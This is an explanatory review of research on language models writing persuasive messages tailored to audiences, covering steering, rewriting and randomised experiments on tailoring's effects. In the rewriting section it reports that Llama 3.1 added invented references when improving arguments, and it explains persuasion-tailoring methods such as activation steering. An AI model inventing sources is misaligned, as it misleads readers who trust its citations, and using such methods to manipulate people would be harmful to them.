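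The index was highest in messages for people aged 45 to 64 in GPT-4o and Llama, and for people over 65 in Mistral. This doesn't support Islam's conclusion that messages for younger people tended to be more assertive.

The index is also an unreliable measure of assertiveness. It counts "can" as a hedge, so "Together, we can power progress" lowers a message's score, though most readers would take it as a rallying cry. In one message for older men, the only agency word that Islam highlights is "storms", from "We've seen storms worsen". The software seems to have classified this noun as a high-agency verb, and gave the message the highest possible agency score.

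Many messages had no agency score because they contained no verbs from the lists. Only 298 of GPT-4o's 440 messages had one, along with 241 of Mistral's and 70 of Llama's. The published averages add up only if the index counts missing scores as zero. Llama's index therefore depends mostly on certainty words and commands, and certainty accounts for its entire gap between men and women.

**The effect of context.** The audit can't support Islam's conclusion that adding a region and a theme made the differences between groups larger. Islam measured style and the index only in the messages with context, because each model wrote just 16 messages without it, which was too few. Islam measured vocabulary in both sets, but by types of word in one and by individual words in the other. A fair test would need several hundred messages without context from each model, and the same scoring for both sets.

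Islam's audit requested only messages that named a group, so it isn't clear whether the models became more assertive for men, less assertive for women, or both. It also didn't compare the models with human campaigners, who may rely on the same stereotypes. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may write differently.

Most importantly, Islam did not show the messages to any readers. A higher index means more assertive wording, which may or may not be more persuasive. A woman over 65 might prefer a warm message to a forceful one, or find the warm one patronising. In the *Science* experiments, the most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which Islam's index doesn't count.

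## How are new arguments made from existing ones?

Campaigns usually have old leaflets, speeches and letters, some of which have already persuaded people. A language model can use such a text as a prototype argument, meaning an existing argument that serves as the example or starting text for new ones. A prototype may be an argument that a researcher picks as typical of a persuasive tactic, one that a campaign puts into a prompt for the model to imitate, or one that the campaign asks the model to rewrite.

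### Typical specimens of a tactic

In *An Unsupervised Domain-Independent Framework for Automated Detection of Persuasion Tactics in Text*, Iyer and Sycara (2019) used prototypes to recognise 14 persuasion tactics, assuming that arguments with the same tactic tend to share a sentence structure, whatever their topic. The tactics included moral appeals, threats or promises, appeals to popularity, and scarcity (presenting something as rare or urgent).

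The software works out the grammar of each sentence and deletes the words, leaving a string of symbols for nouns, verbs, clauses and so on. It compares strings by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. For example, turning "cat" into "cart" takes one insertion, so the distance is 1.

The prototype for a tactic is the median string in a sample of that tactic, the one with the smallest total distance from the others. Suppose strings A and B are 2 edits apart, A and C are 3 apart, and B and C are 4 apart. The totals are 5 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so A is the prototype. The paper illustrates the scarcity prototype with the sentence "Their relationship is not something you see everyday". To classify a new argument, the software measures its distance from all 14 prototypes, adjusts for length, and picks the nearest.

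Iyer and Sycara tested whether software could recognise 14 persuasive tactics in 1,457 arguments from blogs, Reddit, political speeches and US Supreme Court hearings. It recognised 79.8% of the arguments that used reasoning but only 29.6% of those that used scarcity. The average across all tactics was about 53%, compared with 7% for guessing. A second version, which cut the strings into nine segments and joined the median of each into an artificial prototype, did slightly better on all four sources.

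Grammar is a limited guide to persuasion, though. "This soup is not something I cook every day" has almost the same structure as the scarcity example but doesn't urge anyone to do anything. The people who labelled the arguments agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. The method can't write an argument or measure whether one works, but a campaign could use something like it to sort old leaflets by tactic and find a good example of each.

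### Examples to imitate

People learn from examples too. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Persua*, built a tool that showed writers highly rated arguments from the Change My View forum. They labelled 164 arguments for their use of logic, emotion, credibility and evidence, and writers could see how their own mix of these compared. A test with 36 students gave suggestive evidence that the tool improved arguments more than a simpler one did.

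Few-shot prompting is a similar method in which the prompt contains a few examples and the language model continues the pattern. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only instructions.

A model can easily copy the wrong features of a text. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve existing arguments. When the original cited references, Llama 3.1 added invented ones. If a campaign's most successful letter quotes a local doctor, a model writing a new letter based on it might quote a doctor who doesn't exist.

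### Rewriting for liberals and conservatives

In *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies* (2024), El Baff, Al Khatib and colleagues tried to rewrite arguments that had failed with readers of a particular ideology so that they would work on those readers. They collected such arguments for each ideology from debate.org and used language models to produce about 30,000 rewrites, comparing zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting and steering.

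Prompting changes what the model reads. Steering changes the model's internal calculations while it writes. As text passes through a model, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers called activations. The steering method comes from Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, whose team also included El Baff. At each chosen layer, it replaces the usual activations a with

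â = a + λv

where

v = average activations for texts in the target style − average activations for texts in the other styles

The list v is the style vector, and λ sets how strongly it affects the output. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (0.8, 0.1) for texts in the target style and (0.2, 0.5) for the others. Then v is (0.6, −0.4). If λ is 0.5 and the usual activations are (0.4, 0.4), steering changes them to (0.7, 0.2). The model Konen and colleagues used has 4,096 activations in each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

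Researchers steered a language model toward positive or negative sentiment, six emotions, and Shakespearean English. Steering changed answers to open questions, such as what German bread rolls taste like, more than answers to factual ones. When the steering was too strong, the model sometimes wrote nonsense.

Steering toward arguments that persuade conservatives is harder than steering toward joy. A style vector captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts. If many of the arguments that worked on conservatives were about guns, the vector might push the model toward writing about guns as well as toward a style that conservatives like. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that worked on some inputs failed, or had the opposite effect, on others. A campaign also needs access to a model's activations to steer it, which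 rules out most commercial chatbots.

Human and language-model evaluators both clearly preferred El Baff and colleagues' rewrites to the originals. However, a person can prefer a rewritten argument about gun control without changing their mind on the issue.

On ideology, the study mainly found evidence that language models naturally make arguments more effective for liberals. One possible reason is that a model's default style already suits liberal readers, so a rewrite for conservatives has to overcome that default. But Bai and colleagues saw a similar gap whether GPT-3 or a person had written the message, so the model's style may not be the explanation.

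### Rewriting to sound more persuasive

A campaign can also ask a model to make a text more persuasive without naming an audience. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) studied such requests in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*. They took short texts from news articles, social media teasers, election debates, Reddit discussions and conversations about charity. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mixtral paraphrased half of them to sound more persuasive and half to sound less so, while keeping them about the same length. The resulting dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, contains 2,697 originals paired with their rewrites.

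Three people with degrees in the arts or humanities compared the texts in each pair. They chose the one with more persuasive language and said whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy, which counted as 1, 2 or 3. They couldn't call it a tie. The score for a pair is the average of the three judgements, with a plus sign for the original and a minus sign for the rewrite. If two people choose the original, one heavily and one moderately, and the third marginally prefers the rewrite, the score is

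(3 + 2 − 1) / 3 = 1.33

An average near zero can mean either that the texts are similar or that people disagreed about them.

Models were better at making a text less persuasive than at making it more persuasive. When Pauli and colleagues asked for less persuasive language, people's choices of which text was more persuasive closely matched the instruction. The match was weaker when the researchers asked for more persuasive language, and for the Reddit arguments there was no real agreement. Those arguments were already serious attempts to change someone's mind, which may have left the models less to add.

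The researchers then trained a scoring model on the comparisons to test new rewrites without hiring more people. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.845 with the human scores, compared with 0.388 for a simple comparison of the texts' lengths. Unlike the reward model in the *Science* experiments, which learned from changes in people's opinions, the scoring model for Persuasive-Pairs learned what educated readers think persuasive language sounds like.

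In a test on 200 new texts, models asked only to paraphrase tended to make the text less persuasive. Giving the model a role in the prompt could reverse this. When told it was a journalist for a tabloid magazine, Llama 3 usually made the text sound more persuasive, even when asked only to paraphrase. Its language was also more persuasive in the role of an extreme right-wing politician than in that of a centre-right one. These roles describe the writer rather than the reader, so a campaign that asks a model to write as a conservative may get a more forceful text, whether or not conservatives find it more convincing.

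### Planning around the reader's beliefs

ARGUS, a system that Hu (2026), in *ARGUS*, published in August 2026, does much more preparation before it writes. It takes a statement or an existing argument, along with the side it should defend, and works in five stages:

- It searches the web if necessary and lists the claims, assumptions and gaps in the input.
- It describes what someone on the opposing side probably fears, believes and values, and how the argument could fit those values.
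- It plans two to four subtopics and decides whether each should rely mainly on logic, emotion, credibility or evidence. It also anticipates the reader's objection to each subtopic.
- It writes a draft.
- It scores the draft, revises the weakest parts up to twice, and keeps the best version.

In one example, ARGUS had to support the claim that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. It predicted that sceptics would dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so it first defined the term as software that detects danger and reduces harm, then described features such as automatic emergency braking.

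ARGUS targets anyone who disagrees, and its input doesn't include readers' age, sex or religion. The same language model generates both the argument and a guess at what the reader believes.

Language models did most of the judging. GPT-5.4 compared ARGUS's arguments with those from four simpler methods, using 30 inputs from each of three datasets. ARGUS won between 58% and 89% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the model that wrote the arguments. In another test, GPT-5.4 played a sceptical reader and rated how far each argument changed that reader's mind, from 1 for no change to 10 for full persuasion. The table shows the average ratings.

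| Writing model | ARGUS | Single prompt | Best of the other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.88 | 7.41 | 7.46 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 6.52 | 5.74 | 5.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.75 | 7.35 | 7.55 |

These are modest gains for a lot of extra work, and it is doubtful how well they would transfer to people. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that automated methods for scoring arguments tend to agree well with humans, but methods for measuring changes in belief have mixed results. ARGUS also revises its drafts to score well on qualities such as coherence and value alignment, the same qualities the judge assessed.

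Three computer and data science students also ranked the five methods' arguments on 30 propositions, and ARGUS had the best average rank. The students' rankings agreed only weakly, at 0.242 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Hu didn't measure whether the arguments changed the students' opinions.

Hu also tested versions of ARGUS with one stage missing. Removing the model of the reader's beliefs made the arguments worse, but removing the plan hurt them more, and removing the revisions hurt them most. This suggests that the quality of the arguments depends more on careful writing than on the model of the reader. The evidence isn't conclusive, because GPT-5.4 was again the judge, and because many inputs were Reddit posts in which people explained their opinions. Even the version without a model of the reader therefore had the reader's opinions in its input.

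### A library argument for two audiences

Suppose a residents' group wants to save a library and has written this:

> The council should keep Elm Road library open. It costs £90,000 a year and had 30,000 visits last year. Anyone can borrow books, use the computers or join a class for free. If it closes, the nearest library will be four miles away.

The group could ask a model to rewrite the argument for parents of young children:

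> Children get through books quickly, and at Elm Road library they can borrow more for free. It also has free computers and classes. The library costs £90,000 a year and had 30,000 visits last year. If it closes, you'll have to take the children to one four miles away. The council should keep Elm Road open.

A version for retired people might read:

> At Elm Road library you can borrow a novel, use a computer or take a class for free. The library costs £90,000 a year and had 30,000 visits last year. If it closes, the nearest one will be four miles away, which is a long way without a car. The council should keep it open.

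| Stays fixed | Changes |
|---|---|
| The request to the council | The opening |
| The cost and the number of visits | Which services get the most attention |
| The free books, computers and classes | The reader the text seems to address |
| The distance to the nearest library | Why the distance is a problem |

The rewrites are honest, but they rely on guesses about their audiences. Many retired people drive, and some would be annoyed by the suggestion that they don't. Others might care most about the children's section because of their grandchildren.

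Suppose the model had told parents that "30,000 local people rely on the library". This sounds like the original claim, but the original figure was for visits. Someone who goes every week makes 52 visits a year, so the number of people could be much smaller.

### Does a rewrite keep the original meaning?

Small changes like that are easy to miss. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) made one change in each of 80 passages, altering how certain, frequent or precise a claim was. Such a change might turn "may" into "will", or "sometimes" into "usually". Four language models judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. They wrongly approved the changed sentence 23 to 60 percentage points more often, depending on the model, when the text around it had also been rewritten. A short checklist of the passage's commitments reduced these mistakes by 24 to 76 points.

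A campaign could use the same remedy. The residents' group could list its four facts, what each number counts and how certain each claim is, then check every version against the list. The group could check two versions by hand, but it would need software to check 10,000 individual letters. If the software were asked only whether the meaning is the same, it would probably miss many differences.

Human readers notice some of the changes. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), a model rewrote ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning US news channel, to make them more acceptable to readers from the other party. People rated the original and rewritten headlines as fairly close to identical in meaning, but in 38.1% of judgements they said a factual claim had changed.

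Researchers disagree about how much rewriting alters meaning. Huber and Niklaus concluded that their models made arguments shorter and more focused without changing their meaning. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which used student essays from one of the same collections, found that GPT-5 mini's revisions changed the essays' meaning more than human revisions did, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

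Huber and Niklaus looked mainly at features such as tone, sentence structure and coherence, and read a small sample of the texts, while *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compared numerical representations of whole essays, which can change with wording as well as meaning. Neither method measures how many claims became false.

The model's revisions also moved the essays in a common direction, while human revisions varied more. This could be a problem for tailoring, because if the same habits shape every rewrite, the versions for parents and for retired people may be more alike than two versions by different people would be.

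### Better fit or better prose?

A rewrite can beat the original because it suits its audience or because the original was badly written. The second effect could be large. In Huber and Niklaus's study, the models had no information about an audience, but two reviewers who didn't know which text was which preferred Llama 3.1's version 79% of the time on average. The exact figure is uncertain because the reviewers had backgrounds in computer science and agreed on about two-thirds of the texts. Even so, a clear preference for a rewrite over its original, such as El Baff and colleagues found, is not enough to show that tailoring helped.

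A fair test of tailoring also needs a generic rewrite. Suppose the original library argument raises parents' support for the library by 3 points, a generic rewrite raises it by 5, and a rewrite for parents raises it by 5.5. The parents' version beats the original by 2.5 points, but 2 of those come from better writing and only 0.5 from tailoring.

Pauli and colleagues found that a plain request to paraphrase tends to weaken persuasive language. If researchers compare "paraphrase this" with "make this persuasive for parents", the tailored rewrite therefore has an unfair advantage over the generic one. Both prompts should ask for the most persuasive text the model can write, with the same facts and a similar length, and only one should mention parents.

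A language model can improve an argument's prose without improving its reasoning. One of the essays that Huber and Niklaus used claimed that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars into driving down stairs. Llama 3.1 polished the essay but didn't explain or remove the claim. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* found a similar gap in 192 debates on UK politics. Its nine model-based debaters took the top nine places when people judged persuasiveness, but fell substantially when the researchers scored the debates by formal rules of argument.

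## Do messages written for a group persuade it better?

For single written messages, tailoring seems to add little or nothing to a good generic argument. The largest experiment found no gain. Most studies that found a gain either asked people to rate messages or compared a tailored message with a mismatched one. However, one experiment published in 2026 found a small increase in real donations.

### Changes in attitude

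Hackenburg and Margetts ran the cleanest test, with 8,587 Americans. Everyone first reported their demographic and political details, and the researchers then assigned them at random to one of four groups:

- 64% read a tailored message, which GPT-4 wrote using one, three, five, seven or nine true facts about the reader
- 16% read a generic message by GPT-4
- 10% read a mismatched message by GPT-4, based on false facts about them
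- 10% were a control group and read no message.

Each message was about 200 words long and argued for a position on one of four issues. Readers answered five questions about how much they agreed with that position. The table shows how many more points each group moved toward the position than the control group did.

| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Mismatched | Tailored minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
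| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 | −4.6 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 | −2.8 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 | −1.4 |

Tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than generic ones on China and, narrowly, on NATO. Chance could explain the differences on the other two issues, as well as the average deficit of 1.4 points, which has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. Tailoring may have reduced persuasion or made no difference, but it is unlikely to have increased it by more than about 1 point.

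Renewable energy reveals little about tailoring, because support for it was already so high that no kind of message had a detectable effect.

Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't clearly help. Each extra fact was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which could be chance, and messages based on nine facts were not significantly better than those based on one. No single trait worked better than the others. People aged 46 or older changed their views more than younger people after reading a tailored message, but age was the only one of six characteristics checked that showed a difference, and older readers might have been easier to persuade with any message.

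Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may depend more on the policy than on the reader. If so, tailoring might lead a model to replace its strongest argument with a weaker one. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have had an inaccurate or oversimplified idea of what each group believes.

The prompts could also be part of the reason. The prompt for tailored messages included an instruction not to mention the reader's traits or make the tailoring obvious. The generic prompt had no such restriction, which may have made it easier for GPT-4 to write a good message.

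Argyle and colleagues also found that a single tailored message was not clearly better than a single generic one. Their two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, tested GPT-4's arguments against people's existing views on immigration or on whether teachers should bring their own politics into the classroom. All the approaches, including conversations, moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of 2 points, so they might have missed a smaller gain from tailoring.

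One possible reason is that GPT-4 changed how it presented the case for each reader but made much the same case to everyone. The researchers converted each message into numbers that represent its meaning and wording, then plotted the messages so that similar ones appeared close together. The tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, but the clusters overlapped when the researchers plotted one-sentence summaries of each message's main argument.

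### Writing as a fellow partisan

A persuader can also tailor a message by sounding like someone on the reader's side. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* tested this on 4,955 Democrats and Republicans. GPT-4 used the language and beliefs of one party, without naming it, to argue for or against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportation is a good solution to illegal immigration. Other participants read messages that GPT-4 wrote without playing a role, or messages by professional political consultants.

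GPT-4's arguments for a claim were 1.2 points more persuasive when it wrote as a member of the reader's party than when it played no role, but its arguments against a claim were 1.3 points less persuasive in that role. Both differences could be due to chance.

GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive on two of the six positions when it wrote in the role of the reader's party rather than the opposing party. The gain was 4.3 points when it argued that elections are rigged and 3.7 points when it argued against vaccine mandates. For a campaign, the useful comparison is with GPT-4 playing no role. In that comparison, the gain on rigged elections was 2.6 points, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there was no detectable gain on vaccine mandates.

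When GPT-4 took the role of the reader's party, it beat the consultants by 4.9 to 6.7 points on the three positions associated with the political right, and was about level with them on the three associated with the left. But GPT-4 with no role also beat the consultants on the same three right-leaning positions, by 3.4 to 6.3 points, so most of its lead did not come from tailoring.

The role-play may not have been very convincing. Readers correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time.

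### A small test with political values

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, Behl and Zarbock (2025) tailored messages to people's values instead of their demographic traits. They asked 271 German speakers to choose between competing goods, such as lower taxes and a stronger social safety net. GPT-4o turned each person's answers into a political profile, then used it to write messages arguing against that person's views on nuclear power, the national debt limit, banning extremist parties and a motorway speed limit.

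After reading a message, people rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with the position they had originally opposed. The average was 3.22 for generic messages, 3.05 for tailored ones and 2.95 for messages based on an inverted profile. Only the difference between the generic and inverted-profile messages was significant. With about 90 people in each group, the study was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit from tailoring, but the results show no sign of a large one.

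### Ratings and stated spending

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from Matz and colleagues, who ran seven experiments in 2022 and 2023 with GPT-3 and the early ChatGPT. Participants rated messages or said how much they would be willing to spend. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone changed their opinion of a policy or bought anything.

In the first experiment, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts. People one standard deviation more extraverted than average shifted their ratings toward the extravert advertisement by 0.40 standard deviations. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 471 people, the effect was 0.29. Openness also predicted which advertisement people preferred, but agreeableness didn't. In later experiments, people tended to prefer climate appeals that matched their concern for fairness,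 loyalty or authority, but not those that matched their concern for care or purity.

Across the project, 20 of 33 tests found a significant effect. Most of them show only that people prefer a matching message to one written for somebody else. Results were also weaker for spending than for ratings. In one experiment, each person saw just one iPhone advertisement and one climate speech. They rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

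Only the last experiment by Matz and colleagues included generic messages. They invited back 297 people whose personalities they had already measured, and ChatGPT wrote each person advertisements for a weekend in Rome and a pair of Nike trainers, based on that person's most unusual trait. Someone low in conscientiousness might read, "The city is your oyster, and you are the free-spirited pearl."

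For the first advertisement people saw, tailoring raised the Rome trip's rating by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale and the amount they would spend by $117. The spending estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about $5 to $230. When the researchers compared each person's responses to both versions, the difference in spending was $58. None of the gains for the trainers were statistically significant.

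Length may explain some of the difference for Rome. In the examples Matz and colleagues published, the generic advertisement has about 70 words and ends in three hashtags, while the tailored ones run roughly 95 to 120 words and give more detail about what to do there. The prompts asked only for "a short ad", so ChatGPT could make the tailored versions longer.

Simchon and colleagues tested whether political advertisements are more persuasive when they match the reader's openness to experience. They had 440 people, then another 804, rate ten real Facebook advertisements for persuasiveness on a 5-point scale. A language model had scored how well each advertisement suited open people. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the advertisement's score.

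They then asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite real advertisements for people high or low in openness, and tested each model's versions on about 800 people. On a 5-point scale, the effect of matching was 0.01 points for GPT-3, which narrowly missed significance, and 0.03 for ChatGPT. Both effects are tiny, even though the researchers had chosen the pairs of rewrites that differed most.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects can matter in a close election. They estimate that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. But they count people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement crosses the middle of the scale, and people may rate an advertisement slightly higher and still vote the same way. The experiments with rewritten advertisements also had no generic version, so they can't show whether an advertisement written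 for open people is better than one written for everybody.

Ratings don't always favour tailoring, either. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues asked four groups of 200 people in the UK to pick the most appealing of four advertisements for a travel article, one generic and three tailored to their age or sex. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic version (37% to 42% of each group). Only adults over 55 preferred a tailored version, which added themes associated with older people. The advertisements all promoted one article, so the result may not apply widely.

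### Donations

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that tailoring can affect behaviour. Its two experiments had 658 and 642 American participants. Each participant had a 10-cent bonus and saw six social media posts of up to 280 characters, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. Participants could keep the bonus or divide it among the charities.

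GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Within each set, one post was generic, one was tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to someone very different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a mismatched post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, tailored and generic posts raised similar amounts. In the second, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. A tailored post raised about 23% more than a generic one, or about a quarter of a cent, but people may be much less easily swayed when the money is their own.

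The second result combines posts by GPT-4.5 and by people. For GPT-4.5's posts alone, the gain over generic posts narrowly missed significance.

Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers were writing for people like themselves. In the first, students and researchers with training in behavioural science had written for all the groups. This could explain why tailoring helped the human posts more, but it also seemed to help the GPT-4.5 posts more, and those were the same in both experiments. The two samples may just have differed by chance.

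The design also made the posts compete, because all six appeared on one page and every cent given to one charity left less for the other five. A tailored appeal might have taken money from the others without making anyone more generous overall.

People who donated gave a smaller share of their donations to mismatched posts than to tailored ones. The difference was 3.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 8.3 points in the second. In both experiments, people also rated GPT-4.5's mismatched posts as less persuasive than its generic ones.

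Caffier and colleagues therefore advise charities to send generic appeals if they don't trust their data. The ratings support this advice, but the donations in the second experiment don't, because mismatched posts raised almost exactly as much as generic ones. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, by contrast, a mismatched message was half as persuasive as a generic one.

### Why the results disagree

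The table compares the experiments in which a model wrote messages for particular readers.

| Experiment | Tailored to | Outcome | Tailored compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Attitude | 1.4 points lower, could be chance |
| Argyle and colleagues | Answers to survey questions | Attitude | No clear difference |
| Partisan role-play | Party | Attitude | No clear difference |
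| Behl and Zarbock | Political values | Agreement | Slightly lower, could be chance |
| Matz and colleagues, last experiment | Personality | Ratings and stated spending | Higher for Rome, unclear for trainers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Ratings | Not tested |
| El Fraihi and colleagues, survey | Age or sex | Choice of most appealing | Lower in three of four groups |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Demographics and politics | Donations | No clear difference |
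| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Demographics and politics | Donations | Higher |

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from what they compare tailored messages with. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored messages were 4.7 points more persuasive than mismatched ones, a clear difference, but generic messages were more persuasive than either. Without the generic messages, tailoring would have seemed to work very well on that issue. The matching effects in most of the Matz and Simchon experiments could be misleading in the same way.

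The outcome a study measures matters too, because ratings can overstate the effect of tailoring. But this can't explain everything. In the second donation experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), yet the tailored posts seemed to raise more money.

Small samples make the positive results less certain. In the Rome experiment, about 150 people saw each version first, and experiments of that size tend to exaggerate any gain they detect. Hackenburg and Margetts had about 5,500 people in the tailored group and 1,400 in the generic group, but they were spread over four issues.

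The subject of the message may matter just as much. Tailoring might help advertisements for holidays more than arguments about foreign policy. An advertisement for a weekend in Rome can promote nightlife to one person and museums to another, giving each a better reason to go, but a policy on NATO is the same for every reader. Length could also play a part, since the charity posts were only about 36 words long and had little room for more than one well-chosen appeal.

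### Are demographics the wrong traits?

Teeny and Matz blamed Hackenburg and Margetts's result partly on the use of demographic traits instead of psychological ones. They also argued that GPT-4 hadn't tailored the messages enough, and Hackenburg and Margetts accepted this point. Readers in Hackenburg and Margetts's study were only about 4 percentage points more likely to think that a tailored message would appeal to someone "somewhat similar" to them than that a generic one would.

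Teeny and Matz have since developed their view into a framework for research on tailored persuasion. *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), a Kellogg Insight article about the framework, suggests that demographic information may be too broad to be very useful and that more precise information about values and preferences should work better.

The idea is plausible, because knowing someone's trait helps a persuader only if the trait affects how that person thinks about the issue. Suppose two churchgoing women of 61 are deciding whether to support NATO. One bases her view on her faith, the other on her twenty years in the army. A religious argument might persuade the first, but the second could find it irrelevant. A campaign that knows only their age, sex and religion would send both the same message.

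The results so far give this explanation limited support. Party and ideology are closely tied to how Americans think about politics, yet Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailoring to them worked no better than tailoring to other traits. Writing as the reader's own party didn't reliably help either. Behl and Zarbock tailored messages to political values, which are much closer to the information Teeny and Matz recommend, and still found no gain. In Matz and colleagues' own experiments, tailoring also failed for some psychological traits, including agreeableness and whether people focus more on achieving good outcomes or preventing bad ones.

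Tailoring messages to simple traits sometimes works. The second donation experiment used age, sex, politics and religiosity, and Ben Tappin and colleagues had some success with party alone. Tappin's team had data on how each group responded, while GPT-4 had to infer this. The problem may therefore be more with the model's assumptions about demographic traits than with the traits themselves.

These findings don't rule out a benefit for people to whom a trait matters a great deal. Suppose religion shapes the views of one reader in five, and a religious argument moves those readers 3 points further than a generic one. If the two arguments work equally well on everyone else, the average gain is only 0.6 points, which most of these experiments would miss. Researchers could test this better by asking people beforehand how much each trait affects their thinking, then comparing tailored and generic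 messages among those who say it affects them a lot. They could also tailor some messages to demographic traits and others to psychological ones, using the same model, issues and outcome measure.

### Older models

Newer models have since surpassed all the models used in these experiments. Hackenburg and Margetts used GPT-4 as it was in July 2023, and several of the positive results come from weaker models. GPT-4.5, which wrote the charity posts, dates from February 2025.

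Newer models may be better at tailoring. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once, it tended to write a separate sentence for each. A better model could combine the traits into one coherent message. Hackenburg and Margetts expected later models to do better than GPT-4 had, and said their result was probably a lower bound on what tailoring can achieve.

But newer models also write better generic messages. If a new model raised the effect of a tailored message from 5 points to 8 and that of a generic message from 6 to 9, both would be much more persuasive, but a campaign would still do better with the generic message, which requires no data about the audience.

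## Does knowing a person's traits help a chatbot persuade them?

Knowing a person's traits seems to help a chatbot persuade them a little. In the *Science* experiments, the largest so far, models were about 0.4 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale when they had personal information about the people they talked to. The best-known figure from a smaller experiment compares GPT-4 with human debaters, so it doesn't measure how much personal information helped. That experiment has still become the standard evidence for a much bigger benefit.

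### Debates against GPT-4

That experiment is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They recruited 900 people in the US for 600 short written debates. Their design varied three things:

- whether the opponent was another participant or GPT-4
- whether the opponent received information about the person's traits
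- whether the topic was one on which people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions.

This 2 × 2 × 3 design combined two kinds of opponent, two levels of information and three levels of opinion strength into 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. The traits were gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4's instructions were to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing.

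Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, and the researchers then assigned them a side at random. They had four minutes to make their case, three to respond to their opponent and three to conclude, and then rated their agreement again. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, lists topics ranging from whether to keep the penny, on which opinions were weak, to whether colleges should consider race in admissions, on which they were strong.

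The main outcome was the odds that someone would finish with higher agreement with their opponent's side. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no information about the person's traits.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Human with traits | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
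| GPT-4 without traits | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with traits | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

An 81.2% rise in odds is a smaller rise in probability. If the probability starts at 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1.812, and the probability rises to 1.812/2.812, or about 64%. If it starts at 20%, it rises to 31%. Salvi and colleagues describe the 64% as how often GPT-4, when given people's traits, was more persuasive than a human, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive.

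The 81.2% figure is easy to misread because it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), for example, cites the experiment as showing that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponents' demographic data.

The fair comparison is between GPT-4 with a person's traits and GPT-4 without them. The traits raised GPT-4's odds of persuading someone by about 49% (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49), which would turn a 50% chance into about 60%. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range from almost no increase to slightly more than a doubling of the odds.

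Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates, so if the true gain from tailoring is small, the experiment probably exaggerated it.

The debate format may also have affected the result. In every condition except GPT-4 with traits, people tended to move toward the side they had been arguing for. Defending a position for ten minutes can apparently make it more attractive, even when the position was assigned. Part of GPT-4's success with traits may therefore have come from counteracting this effect of the debate. Someone talking to a campaign's chatbot wouldn't normally have to argue for an assigned side.

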